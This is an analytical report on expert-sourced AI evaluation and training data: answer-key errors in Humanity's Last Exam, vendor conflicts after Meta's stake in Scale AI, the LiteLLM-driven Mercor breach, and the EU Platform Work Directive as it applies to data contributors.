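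Microsoft AI's diagnosis study, published in *Science* in October 2026, raises the same problem, though its cases have more definite answers. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes the test. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and has to request each further finding from a "gatekeeper" model, which reveals only what they ask for. The researchers record the final diagnosis and the cost of the tests ordered.

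In the October study, Microsoft's system got 83% of the complex cases right, compared with 36% for general practitioners and general internists who could consult reference materials. On common emergency cases, it was about 1.7 times as accurate as the doctors. These figures come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), which attributes much of the improvement to the underlying models rather than Microsoft's method of coordinating them.

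One objection is that the study left out the specialists and teams who would handle such complex cases in practice. The conditions have become fairer, though, since the 2025 version, in which 21 generalists worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues and got 19.9% right, as reported in The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Another objection, which EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes, is that a simulation can't establish whether patients would do better. Both are good reasons not to replace a hospital's specialists on this evidence, but they are a much weaker defence of the idea that a developer can hire a typical generalist to mark a frontier model's diagnoses.

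Experts can still help set a standard that most of them would fail to meet. The doctors in Microsoft's study were scored against answers from published cases, which other doctors had worked through with far more information. A panel can also outperform its members. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 patient descriptions into three levels of risk. Their individual agreement with an adjudicated standard, measured by a version of kappa, ranged from 0.15 to a near-perfect 0.93. Five of the 11 models equalled or beat the clinicians' pooled result of 0.52. Several models confused the lowest risk level with the highest, but none of the clinicians did.

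This makes a quick verdict from one ordinary expert less valuable to a client, and a slow, well-informed panel more valuable. The panel costs more per question, but a client who turns its conclusions into a rubric can reuse them. Some questions will never have a confirmed answer to check against, such as how bluntly to tell a patient that a treatment is unlikely to work. Even a model that diagnoses better than doctors may not be good at deciding what to tell patients.

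## Humanity's Last Exam: how wrong answers passed expert review

A client that reuses experts' conclusions also reuses their mistakes. The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions that Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025. Reviewers with graduate degrees examined the questions before release, but the organisers later estimated that experts dispute about 15% of them.

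### An open call with prizes

By 2024 leading models scored above 90% on popular academic tests, which made it hard to tell them apart. The exam's organisers invited experts anywhere to send in harder questions and offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 each for the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which appeared in Nature as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

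Contributors had to supply a question, its answer and an explanation of the solution. Several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, tried each question before any reviewer saw it. A short-answer question went forward only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. A model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the contributor's, which nobody else had checked yet. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts.

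Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the human reviewers came from Outlier, the platform Scale also uses for its managed work. In the first round, one to three of them read each question, scored it and suggested improvements. According to the organisers' longer account, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers were told to look for precise questions with a single, objectively correct answer, but didn't have to verify the whole rationale if that would take more than five minutes. In the second round, organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions from about 6,000 candidates.

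Under the five-minute rule, reviewing 13,000 questions would take about 1,100 hours, compared with 13,000 hours at an hour each. But when a question stumps the best models, a specialist often can't confirm its answer in five minutes, so reviewers didn't have to check many of the answers that most needed checking.

After release, the organisers paid outsiders to report serious errors until 21 March 2025. They removed questions for which they accepted an error report, along with questions that a web search could easily answer. They replaced some of these from a reserve and finalised the set at 2,500 questions.

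### The FutureHouse audit

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 text-only questions. An agent called Crow compared each answer and rationale with published research, and independent specialists also assessed questions. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers and supported about half. The remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

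One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only about five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may not behave like a noble gas and doesn't appear in published lists of terrestrial noble gases.

Another question asked how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the US pharmacy standard as allowing an hour for vials but requiring immediate use for ampoules. On that reading, a model that answered "immediately" would have been correct but marked wrong, and its answer would have helped the question pass the filter.

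An answer that contradicts published research isn't always wrong. The organisers accepted questions based on unpublished research, and published papers can be mistaken. FutureHouse challenged an answer that snakeflies feed on nectar, partly because it could find no record of this. That is weaker evidence than a study showing that they don't. FutureHouse also had an interest in the result, because the audit demonstrated its own agent. The ampoule example is harder to dismiss, because anyone can look up the standard.

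Reviewers didn't have to spend more than five minutes on each rationale, though they could. Ríos slightly overstates this rule, writing that they had instructions to spend no more than five minutes.

The organisers, Phan and colleagues, responded by having experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions again, and found disagreement on about 18% of them. They estimated 15.4% for the whole public test. They argue that much of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% comes from how disagreement is counted. If one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, their 18% rises to 25%, just below the bottom of FutureHouse's range.

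So the two audits differ mainly in how many experts must object before a question counts as bad. The organisers add that expert disagreement is normal in difficult tests and that physicians often disagree about complex cases. This defence works better for HealthBench, where physicians judge open-ended advice. The exam's contributors had to supply one unambiguous answer that specialists would accept, so frequent disagreement suggests that many questions did not meet the exam's entry requirement.

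### How the filter concentrates mistakes

FutureHouse blamed the rule that models had to fail each question. A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 5% have a wrong official answer. The models "fail" all of those because they don't reproduce the contributor's mistake. They also fail 10% of the sound questions.

| Official answer | Submitted | Models "fail" | Retained |
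|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Right | 950 | 10% | 95 |

The filter retains 145 questions, of which 50 have wrong answers:

50 / (50 + 95) = 0.34

Contributors were right 95% of the time, but about 34% of the retained questions have wrong answers because the filter removed most of the questions with correct answers and left the contributors' errors in.

As models improve, a larger share of the retained questions are wrong. If the models fail half the sound questions, that share is 9.5%, but it rises to 72% if they fail 2% of them. A client that updates its filter with every new model will therefore collect a higher proportion of mistakes, even if its contributors are as careful as before.

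The exam's numbers fit this explanation. About 19% of attempts passed the model filter, so errors in only about 5% of attempts would have been enough to give 29% of the passing questions wrong answers. This is a rough comparison, because contributors could try several versions of a question and reviewers later discarded most of the 13,000 that passed. The filter would also have rejected some wrong answers because a model made the same mistake as the contributor.

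Ordinary review can't easily undo the effect. In the invented example, if reviewers caught half the wrong answers and kept every sound question, 21% of the remaining answers would still be wrong. Reviewers would have to catch 90% of the wrong answers to get back to the 5% error rate that contributors started with.

Contributors get no warning of a mistake in their answer either, because they see every model fail the question, just as they would if it were excellent.

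### Corrected versions

FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

In *HLE-Verified*, a team at Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They accepted 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. In one medical question, for example, the official answer placed the damage causing an eye-muscle paralysis in the wrong part of the brainstem.

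The 27% figure understates how much of the exam was sound. Many corrections changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score, and "uncertain" often meant that the team lacked the expertise to decide. Model scores give a better estimate. After the corrections, GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points on the whole text-only test and 38 points on the questions whose wording or official answer had changed. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up about 26% of the test. Most of the other models' scores give a similar figure. Some of these changes only repaired notation, but most faulty official answers were simply wrong.

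The gains probably slightly overstate the improvement. Models helped flag suspect questions and propose corrections, so the revised answers may lean towards the answers models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues limited this risk by giving human experts the final decision and treating agreement among models as a warning rather than proof.

Wrong official answers also exaggerate the exam's other main result, that models are overconfident. A model that gives the right answer with 95% confidence looks badly overconfident if the official answer is wrong. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 45 to 36.

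These errors matter more as models improve. The best models scored below 10% when the exam came out, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 49.8% without tools, according to ddxgz's *Frontier Model Benchmarks Need Maintenance, Audits, and Rolling Updates*. Suppose 18% of the official answers are wrong and a model never matches them. Those questions would account for about a fifth of the apparent failures of a model that scores 8%, and over a third for one that scores 50%. A model that got everything right would score only 82%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam as a legacy test in *Intelligence Benchmarking* and uses a 1,000-question set called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

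### Paying people to defeat a model

The same pressure exists wherever contributors earn money for tasks that a model fails. Mercor's contributors write "stumpers" against a deadline, and a subtle mistake in the reference answer can save them hours of looking for a real weakness in the model. This can happen even when contributors are honest, because those who stop revising as soon as the model appears to fail will stop early whenever their own answer is wrong.

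An error in the answer key does more harm when the client uses the tasks for training. In a test, the model loses a point, but in reinforcement learning it can be rewarded every time it gives the wrong answer and penalised for the right one.

Using easy questions doesn't remove the problem. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 simple prompts chosen partly because it would be surprising if a leading model failed them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, so few of the reference answers can be wrong, unless the models make the same mistakes as the people who wrote them. But DeepMind also opened a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that frontier models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). If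 people tried 1,000 everyday questions, 1% of which had wrong reference answers, and models failed 3% of the rest, the apparent failures would include 10 questions with wrong answers and about 30 with right ones, so a quarter of the reference answers would be wrong. These errors would at least be easier to catch, since most people can count the coffee mugs in a picture but very few can check an answer about an obscure bone in a hummingbird.

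### What it costs to catch the errors

Four checks could reduce the problem, and each catches different mistakes. The costs in the table are rough judgements.

| Check | Cost | Most likely to catch | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent solving | Often hours of a specialist's time per question | Slips in reasoning, ambiguous wording | Mistakes that the solver shares with the author |
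| Source check | Minutes with an AI search agent, longer for a person | Facts that published work contradicts | Errors in original derivations and unpublished results |
| Second specialist reads the rationale | Usually less than solving from scratch | Missing steps, misapplied standards | Errors in a persuasive argument |
| Paid error reports | A reward for each accepted report, plus time to judge them all | Errors that outsiders happen to notice | Questions that nobody chooses to examine |

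Independent solving is the most demanding check because the solver works without seeing the official answer. In the earlier example of 145 retained questions, suppose a specialist solves 60% of the 95 sound ones and never gives the official answer when it is wrong. The specialist then agrees with the official answer on 57 questions and disagrees on 88. Dropping all 88 would remove every error, but also 38 sound questions that the specialist found too hard, which are often the ones the client wanted most. Someone has to settle the disagreements, which adds to the cost.

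Model answers can be used for a less expensive version of this check. When several models give the same answer and it differs from the official one, the question is worth rechecking. The difficulty filter has already collected these answers. The models may all be making the same mistake, so a person still has to decide whether the official answer is wrong.

Source checks suit chemistry and medicine, where an answer often rests on a published measurement or rule. They are much less useful for mathematics, which makes up 41% of the exam. A checker can also repeat the question writer's error by finding the same misleading page. FutureHouse suspected that a presentation on a California pharmacy regulator's website had caused the mistake about ampoules.

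A client that uses second specialists has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. Suppose 34% of answers are wrong before review, and two reviewers working independently each catch 80% of the wrong answers but also object to 10% of the sound ones. If one objection is enough to remove a question, 2.5% of the remaining answers are wrong, and 19% of the sound questions are lost. If both reviewers must object, only 1% of the sound questions are lost, but 16% of the remaining answers are wrong. For a test, it is usually better to remove a question after one objection, since a missing question does less harm than a wrong answer.

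Paid error reports are cheap because the client pays only for mistakes that someone finds, but nobody has to read every question. The exam's scheme also gave outsiders limited reason to put in much work. Scale AI's published terms let the organisers alone decide whether a report was valid and whether to pay for it. Only the first person to report an error could expect payment, and anyone who posted an error publicly lost the chance of a reward. FutureHouse still found many disputed answers four months after the scheme closed. Error reports work best as a permanent addition to other checks, because new research can overturn an answer that was correct when it was written.

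The organisers could probably have afforded more checking before release. Paying two specialists to spend an hour each on every one of the 2,500 final questions would have cost $425,000 at $85 an hour, the average rate Mercor later paid its experts. That is less than the prize pool, though many questions would have needed longer. Doing the same for all 13,000 questions that passed the model screening would have cost $2.2 million, so it makes sense to run cheaper checks first and use specialists only on the questions that remain.

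A client could also hold back most of each prize until an independent specialist had reached the same answer, which would give contributors a reason to check their work before submitting it. This would discourage questions that only a handful of people can answer, but a client that can't find a second person to confirm an answer has little basis for marking a model's answer wrong.

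## Meta's stake in Scale AI and the Mercor breach

A developer that orders expert work has to tell the vendor what it wants, and the vendor usually works for the developer's competitors too. Two events less than a year apart gave developers cause for alarm about this arrangement. In June 2025, Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI, which was then supplying several of Meta's rivals. In March 2026, attackers breached Mercor, which had taken on some of the work those rivals withdrew from Scale.

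### Meta buys 49% of Scale

Meta paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). The price valued Scale at $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to run Meta's new superintelligence lab and took roughly ten employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer, and a statement from Scale AI (2026) also names him as chairman of its board.

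Meta's shares in Scale are non-voting, but its rivals were more worried about what Meta might learn than about its control of the company. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) reports that Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Within days of the news, Google was talking to Scale's competitors about moving the work. Microsoft was also pulling back, and a source said xAI wanted to leave. Scale said that its business remained strong and that it was committed to protecting customers' data. None of these reports contains evidence that Meta saw a rival's files.

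OpenAI's withdrawal is weaker evidence of the deal's effect. A spokesperson told Metz that the company had begun winding down its work with Scale before Meta invested, because it needed more specialised expertise, and that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. Google had also been looking for other vendors for more than a year. The deal probably hastened departures that were already likely.

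Scale's competitors benefited immediately. Handshake's chief executive told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight", and Mercor told Business Insider that it was picking up projects from clients leaving Scale. In July 2025 Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, blamed excessive bureaucracy and "shifts in market demand". CRN's *Scale AI Layoffs Hit 14 Percent Of Staff After Meta’s $14.8B Investment* also mentions questions about how Scale secured its training documents.

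Scale's revenue still rose, to just under $1 billion in 2025. That total includes work for Meta, which is still a client, so it doesn't show how much business Scale kept from Meta's rivals. Droege shifted investment from data labelling towards AI applications for companies and governments. In July 2026 Scale expected the applications business to overtake the data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). The new chief executive, Francis deSouza, came from Google Cloud. His background is in enterprise sales, not model research, according to Dina's *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (2026).

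In early December 2026, Scale laid off dozens more people from its frontier data team but said it would keep investing in that business. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) lists OpenAI and Google among the laboratories the team helps. This is hard to reconcile with the reports from 2025, unless some work continued or the list is out of date.

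### What a rival can learn from an order

Reuters reports that Scale's clients often gave it proprietary data and prototype products. Even a plain task specification can be revealing. Suppose a developer orders spreadsheet tasks from 60 Japanese tax accountants, asks for tasks that its current model fails, and wants them in six weeks. A rival who saw the order could guess that the developer is planning an accounting product for Japan, that its model can't yet do the work, and roughly when it hopes to fix that. The rubric would also show what the developer considers a good answer. If the accountants also compare answers from an unreleased model, the rival would see samples of that model's output.

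Later orders may be worth even more to the rival. Suppose the developer pays $100,000 each for four kinds of training data, trains on all of them, and then reorders only one, in ten times the quantity. The rival can infer which kind helped without running the experiment, which cost the developer $400,000 in data.

Code names hide clients' identities from contributors, but the vendor's managers must know who the clients are to bill them. The managers can also compare orders from several laboratories, which no laboratory can do.

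### From LiteLLM to Mercor

The attack on Mercor began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models. LiteLLM's developers checked new releases with a security scanner called Trivy, which attackers had tampered with. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the developers hadn't specified a fixed version of the scanner and ran it where it could read the passwords for publishing new releases. The attackers used those passwords to put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, on 24 March 2026.

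The two versions searched any computer that installed them for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, and sent what they found to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but an alert from NHS Digital says PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, about three hours after that start time. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports 97 million LiteLLM downloads a month. At that rate, people and automated systems would download it about 90,000 times in an average 40 minutes and 400,000 times in three hours. Many of them would have requested a specific older version, which was safe.

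Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The company said it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were examining it, but it did not answer questions about what the attackers had taken. It is therefore a guess, though a fairly safe one, that the attackers found a key to Mercor's storage among the stolen credentials.

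The details of the theft come from the attackers and from people suing Mercor. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of data and posted samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal tickets and two videos of contributors talking to Mercor's AI. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, divides the stolen data into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. It presents the four-terabyte total as Mercor's finding, but Nolan attributes it to Lapsus$. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the evidence points to TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, despite the claims made under the Lapsus$ name.

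The samples make it likely that someone took real data, but a gang that wants a ransom has a strong incentive to exaggerate the amount. The amount is also a poor guide to the harm, because a rubric and its instructions might take up less space than one second of interview video, yet a competing laboratory would much rather have the rubric. Reports that the attackers obtained clients' data sets and project details remain unconfirmed.

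### What the clients did

Meta suspended all its work with Mercor indefinitely after the data breach, according to AI News' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), a repost of a Wired article. Contributors on Meta's projects could not log hours during the pause, so some lost their income. The breach may also have exposed their passports.

OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the attackers had obtained its proprietary data. It said the breach did not affect its users' data, as reported in Benzinga's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach*. According to GRC Report, Anthropic was also reviewing its exposure, though it had made no public comment by early April.

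Meta doesn't seem to have announced a return to Mercor. Mercor kept growing despite losing such a large client. Other laboratories presumably decided that access to its experts was worth the risk of another leak.

The first class action, filed on 1 April, alleged that Mercor's poor security had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* counted at least four suits, whose claims included negligence and breach of an implied contract. By 22 April there were at least seven, according to Bindley's *USA* (2026), an extract from a Wall Street Journal article. The data at issue included recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by a law firm that filed one of the suits, describes the people affected as candidates and contractors. No settlement or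 judgment seems to be public.

Lawsuits may not give vendors much reason to spend more on security. The biggest data-breach cases have settled for $1 to $5 per person, with more for some people who could document losses. At $5 each, 40,000 people would receive $200,000, less than two hours of Mercor's revenue in early 2026. A smaller case involving faces and Social Security numbers could cost far more per person, but losing one large client would probably still hurt a vendor more.

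### Why so much data collects at the vendor

Clients want proof that the doctor grading their model is a doctor, so vendors ask for identity documents, face scans and recorded interviews. Vendors also collect tax forms and bank details to pay contributors, and screenshots to check that they work the hours they bill. These records make the work more trustworthy, but a thief could use them to impersonate contributors, who can't change their faces the way they would change a stolen password.

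The client often sees only an identification number for each contributor, which protects contributors from the client. Someone, usually the vendor, must still keep the list that matches numbers to names. A platform's own records therefore become more valuable as it hides more about contributors from its clients.

Vendors also have reasons to keep these files after the first check. A pass in one Mercor interview counts towards similar roles, a contributor may dispute a pay deduction, and a banned person may try to return under another name. Applicants who never get work also have files. Only a small fraction of Mercor's network works in a given week, so most people in its records may be earning nothing from it.

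Vendors accumulate their clients' secrets in the same way. A vendor needs instructions and rubrics to train contributors, the model's answers for people to judge, and past work to settle disputes about quality. An attacker who breaks into a vendor may therefore get the methods of several laboratories at once.

### Contractors who read users' conversations

Contributors also see data from the developer's customers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a 404 Media investigation (Cox, 2026), reports that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and criticise several possible replies. The guides Cox saw were meant to make ChatGPT less flattering and less likely to present itself as human. Anthropic confirmed it also uses human review to improve its models.

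Contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person lives. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private, so they did not expect a stranger to read it.

OpenAI replied that it runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, before contractors see them. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of the filter that the model can miss unusual identifiers and can remove too much or too little when there is little context. Under the guides, contractors are supposed to report any personal information they find, but they will already have read it.

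Even a small error rate matters at this scale. If, to use invented figures, 2% of a million conversations contained identifying information and the filter caught 95% of those, 1,000 would still reach a contractor. Stricter filtering would let fewer through but could remove details that graders need. Physicians grading HealthBench disagreed more often when a conversation lacked relevant details, and a nurse can't judge advice about a wound if the filter has removed the patient's age and medical history.

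Real conversations show what people need from a chatbot better than prompts that contributors are paid to invent. That is a good reason to ask users prominently for permission to use their conversations, rather than rely on them not to notice.

### Four ways to limit the damage

**Several vendors.** A developer with several suppliers can leave one quickly, as Google planned to do. This helps most when a vendor's ownership changes, but does less against theft. Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, independently of the others. With one vendor, the developer has a 5% chance of losing everything it shared. With four, the chance of at least one breach is

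1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185

If four vendors each hold a quarter of the data, most breaches expose only that quarter. But if all four need the same instructions to do comparable work, using four vendors nearly quadruples the chance that those instructions are exposed. The risks also aren't independent, because vendors use the same software, and the LiteLLM compromise affected thousands of companies at once. The developer also has to manage four sets of contributors and reconcile their standards, and contributors who register with all four vendors give each one a copy of their passport.

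Brendan Foody of Mercor told Reuters in 2025 that many laboratories wanted to hire their own labellers to keep their data secure. Mercor sells the technology to recruit them. Hiring in-house removes the outside vendor, but a laboratory can then no longer get 50 chemists one month and none the next. Few developers could keep staff for every language and medical specialty, and employees are poorly placed to judge their employer's model independently.

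Meta's experience suggests that existing staff are not an easy substitute, and that keeping the work in-house doesn't prevent leaks. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes open revolt in a unit of 6,500 people after Meta drafted engineers to label data. The same month, Meta paused a programme that collected data from its employees to train AI, following a backlash and leaks of private staff chats (*'Watching Really Smart People'*, International Business Times UK, 2026).

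A vendor can keep identity documents, interviews and each client's files in separate systems, with different keys that expire quickly, so that a stolen key opens only one system for a short time. Dholakia and Jaff found that a shared environment and long-lived passwords had let the attackers in, and they adopted the same principles for LiteLLM's releases after March. LiteLLM (2026) reports that an attacker still got past several independent controls, and that its release pipeline published another malicious version on 21 October.

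Storing contributors' data separately also makes the vendor's work harder. Software that catches account sharing may need to compare a face scan with typing patterns and payment details, which is much easier when they are all in one place. Prolific has an outside firm check documents, which is a partial version of this defence, though contributors then have to trust two companies.

A vendor could **retain less data** by deleting each passport image after checking it and keeping only a dated record that it matched. If 10,000 people apply each month, a vendor that keeps every document for three years holds 360,000 people's documents, while one that deletes them after 90 days holds about 30,000. Deletion makes it harder for the vendor to recognise people it has banned and to review disputed decisions, and honest contributors may have to send their documents again. If interview recordings are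 deleted too, the vendor can't use them later to check whether its interviews select good experts.

Deletion looks like the best value of the four for identity documents, because it works however the attackers get in. It can't protect rubrics and prompts while people are still using them. A client can write a deletion date for those into the contract, but would need access to the vendor's systems or an outside auditor to check that the vendor met it.

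## The EU Platform Work Directive and the status of contributors

Contributors' protection against a vendor comes mostly from the vendor's own policies, which the vendor can change. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives some contributors legal rights. It helps people who work through platforms establish that they are employees, and it limits how platforms can use software to monitor, rate and suspend them. Its definitions also cover people who grade chatbots at home, although public debate has centred on delivery riders and taxi drivers.

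Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of it into law, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that unions fear some governments will use implementation to weaken existing labour law. The Directive forbids states from using it to justify lowering protection.

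The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has transposed it. A contributor in Germany still has to rely on existing German law and on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Regulators can still penalize platforms under older rules, though. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

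### Which vendors count as platforms

The Directive defines a digital labour platform by four conditions. The platform provides a service at least partly online, it does so at a customer's request, and organising paid work by individuals is an essential part of that service. It also uses automated systems to monitor those individuals, or to make or support decisions about them, such as who gets which task.

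According to the directive's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide courts but don't bind them, a website that merely lists jobs or freelancers is not a platform, but microwork and crowdwork sites are. The recitals give tagging as an example of the work on these sites.

Self-service platforms such as Prolific fit this description best. Prolific's software controls who sees each study, and its quality score affects who gets work. The company could argue that people who answer a survey are taking part in research rather than working. That may be right for a psychology experiment, but the argument is weak when a developer pays people to compare answers and trains a model on their choices.

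Marketplaces probably qualify too. Mercor, for example, uses software to interview and monitor the people it supplies. Handshake may qualify only in part, because its student job board just lists vacancies, while its paid expert projects look like platform work.

Managed services are harder to classify. Surge or Scale could argue that it sells data and that the client never asked for anyone's labour. But the vendor organises the labour to fill the client's order, its software assigns the tasks, and the data would not exist without the contributors. One recital also mentions platforms whose customer is another company in the same group, which resembles the relationship between DataAnnotation and its parent, Surge. A court is unlikely to treat that structure as a complete defence, but none seems to have ruled on it.

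Vendors can't avoid the rules by hiring through an intermediary, because member states must give people hired that way the same protection, where appropriate by making both companies liable. Subcontracting is already a problem in German food delivery, and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a proposal to require platforms there to employ riders directly.

### Where the contributor works

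The Directive applies to work performed in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. It covers a translator in Vilnius who grades answers for a San Francisco vendor, but not a translator in London or Nairobi who does the same task, even if the client is Mistral in Paris.

It is difficult to check where online work is done. If someone in Caracas works through a rented German account, the vendor's records will list the work as done in Germany. According to the directive's recitals, it is often unclear where online platform work takes place and who does it.

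A vendor could also avoid the Directive by recruiting nobody in the EU, which might require only a country filter. Mercor did something similar when a project paid less than the minimum wage in some American states. Excluding the EU would make it hard for a vendor to serve clients who want Slovak or Estonian, since most people who speak those languages well live there.

### The presumption of employment

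If facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, a court must presume that the person is its employee. To rebut the presumption, the platform must prove that the relationship is not employment under national law. The contract's label for the person does not determine their status.

The Directive doesn't list the facts that trigger the presumption of employment. Each country decides for itself what counts as direction and control, so the same contributor might be an employee in Italy and self-employed in Estonia. The presumption covers only the period from 2 December 2026 onward, and it doesn't apply to tax, criminal or social security cases unless a country chooses otherwise.

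A physician who spends 30 hours a week on one Mercor project, with a target time for each task and software recording her screen, has good evidence of control. Someone who picks a 15-minute study on Prolific once a month has very little. On Prolific, the client writes the instructions and decides whether to approve the work, so the platform could argue that the client holds any control. The employer then has to be identified under national law, which is a problem for a contributor who knows the client only by a code name.

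### Limits on data and secrecy

The directive's rules on automated systems protect self-employed people as well as employees. Platforms may not use these systems to process data about a person's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, or to infer traits such as ethnicity, political opinions or health. They also may not collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. These limits apply from the start of recruitment, so they also cover AI interviews.

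Under the directive, a vendor may still compare a contributor's new selfie with that person's own identity document, if privacy law otherwise allows it, but may not identify someone by searching for their face in a database of other people's faces. It therefore can't use such a search to catch a banned spammer who returns with a new name and passport.

Some participant filters may also breach the directive. A developer testing a mental-health chatbot might want people with depression, but a filter that uses their diagnosis to decide who sees the task appears to process data about their psychological state. Filters for ethnicity or politics are easier to defend when they use what people have reported about themselves, because the platform is not inferring it. But a recital rules out consent as a legal basis for processing platform workers' data, so the vendor would need another one. HUMAINE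 didn't face this problem because it recruited only in the US and the UK.

Platforms must also tell people in writing which automated systems they use, what data the systems rely on, and the main factors in the systems' decisions and their relative importance. They must state the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. The articles on disclosure have no exception for anti-fraud methods. A vendor could probably disclose that it monitors pasting and typing speed without publishing the exact thresholds, but keeping a whole category of checks secret would be hard to justify.

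Contributors also gain the right to take their ratings to another platform. A lawyer whose rubrics are confidential could still show her ratings to a new vendor.

### A suspended nurse

A nurse in Milan submits a wound-care task and leaves to collect her child. She misses a face check, and software freezes her account.

Under the Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, so the software should not have suspended her account alone. The recitals define restriction broadly enough to include losing access to tasks. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and a contact person with whom she can discuss it. Prolific's practice of withholding the specific reason for a hold would be difficult to reconcile with the requirement to give written reasons.

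If she is suspended on 1 March and asks for a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to reply in writing. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the decision. Read literally, this deadline is 15 March, before the reply is due. If the platform can't correct the suspension, it must offer compensation. An appeal that takes four weeks would miss both deadlines.

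Most of these rights don't depend on whether she is an employee:

| Right | Employee | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data collection | Yes | Yes |
| Information about automated systems | Yes | Yes |
| Suspension decided by a human | Yes | Yes |
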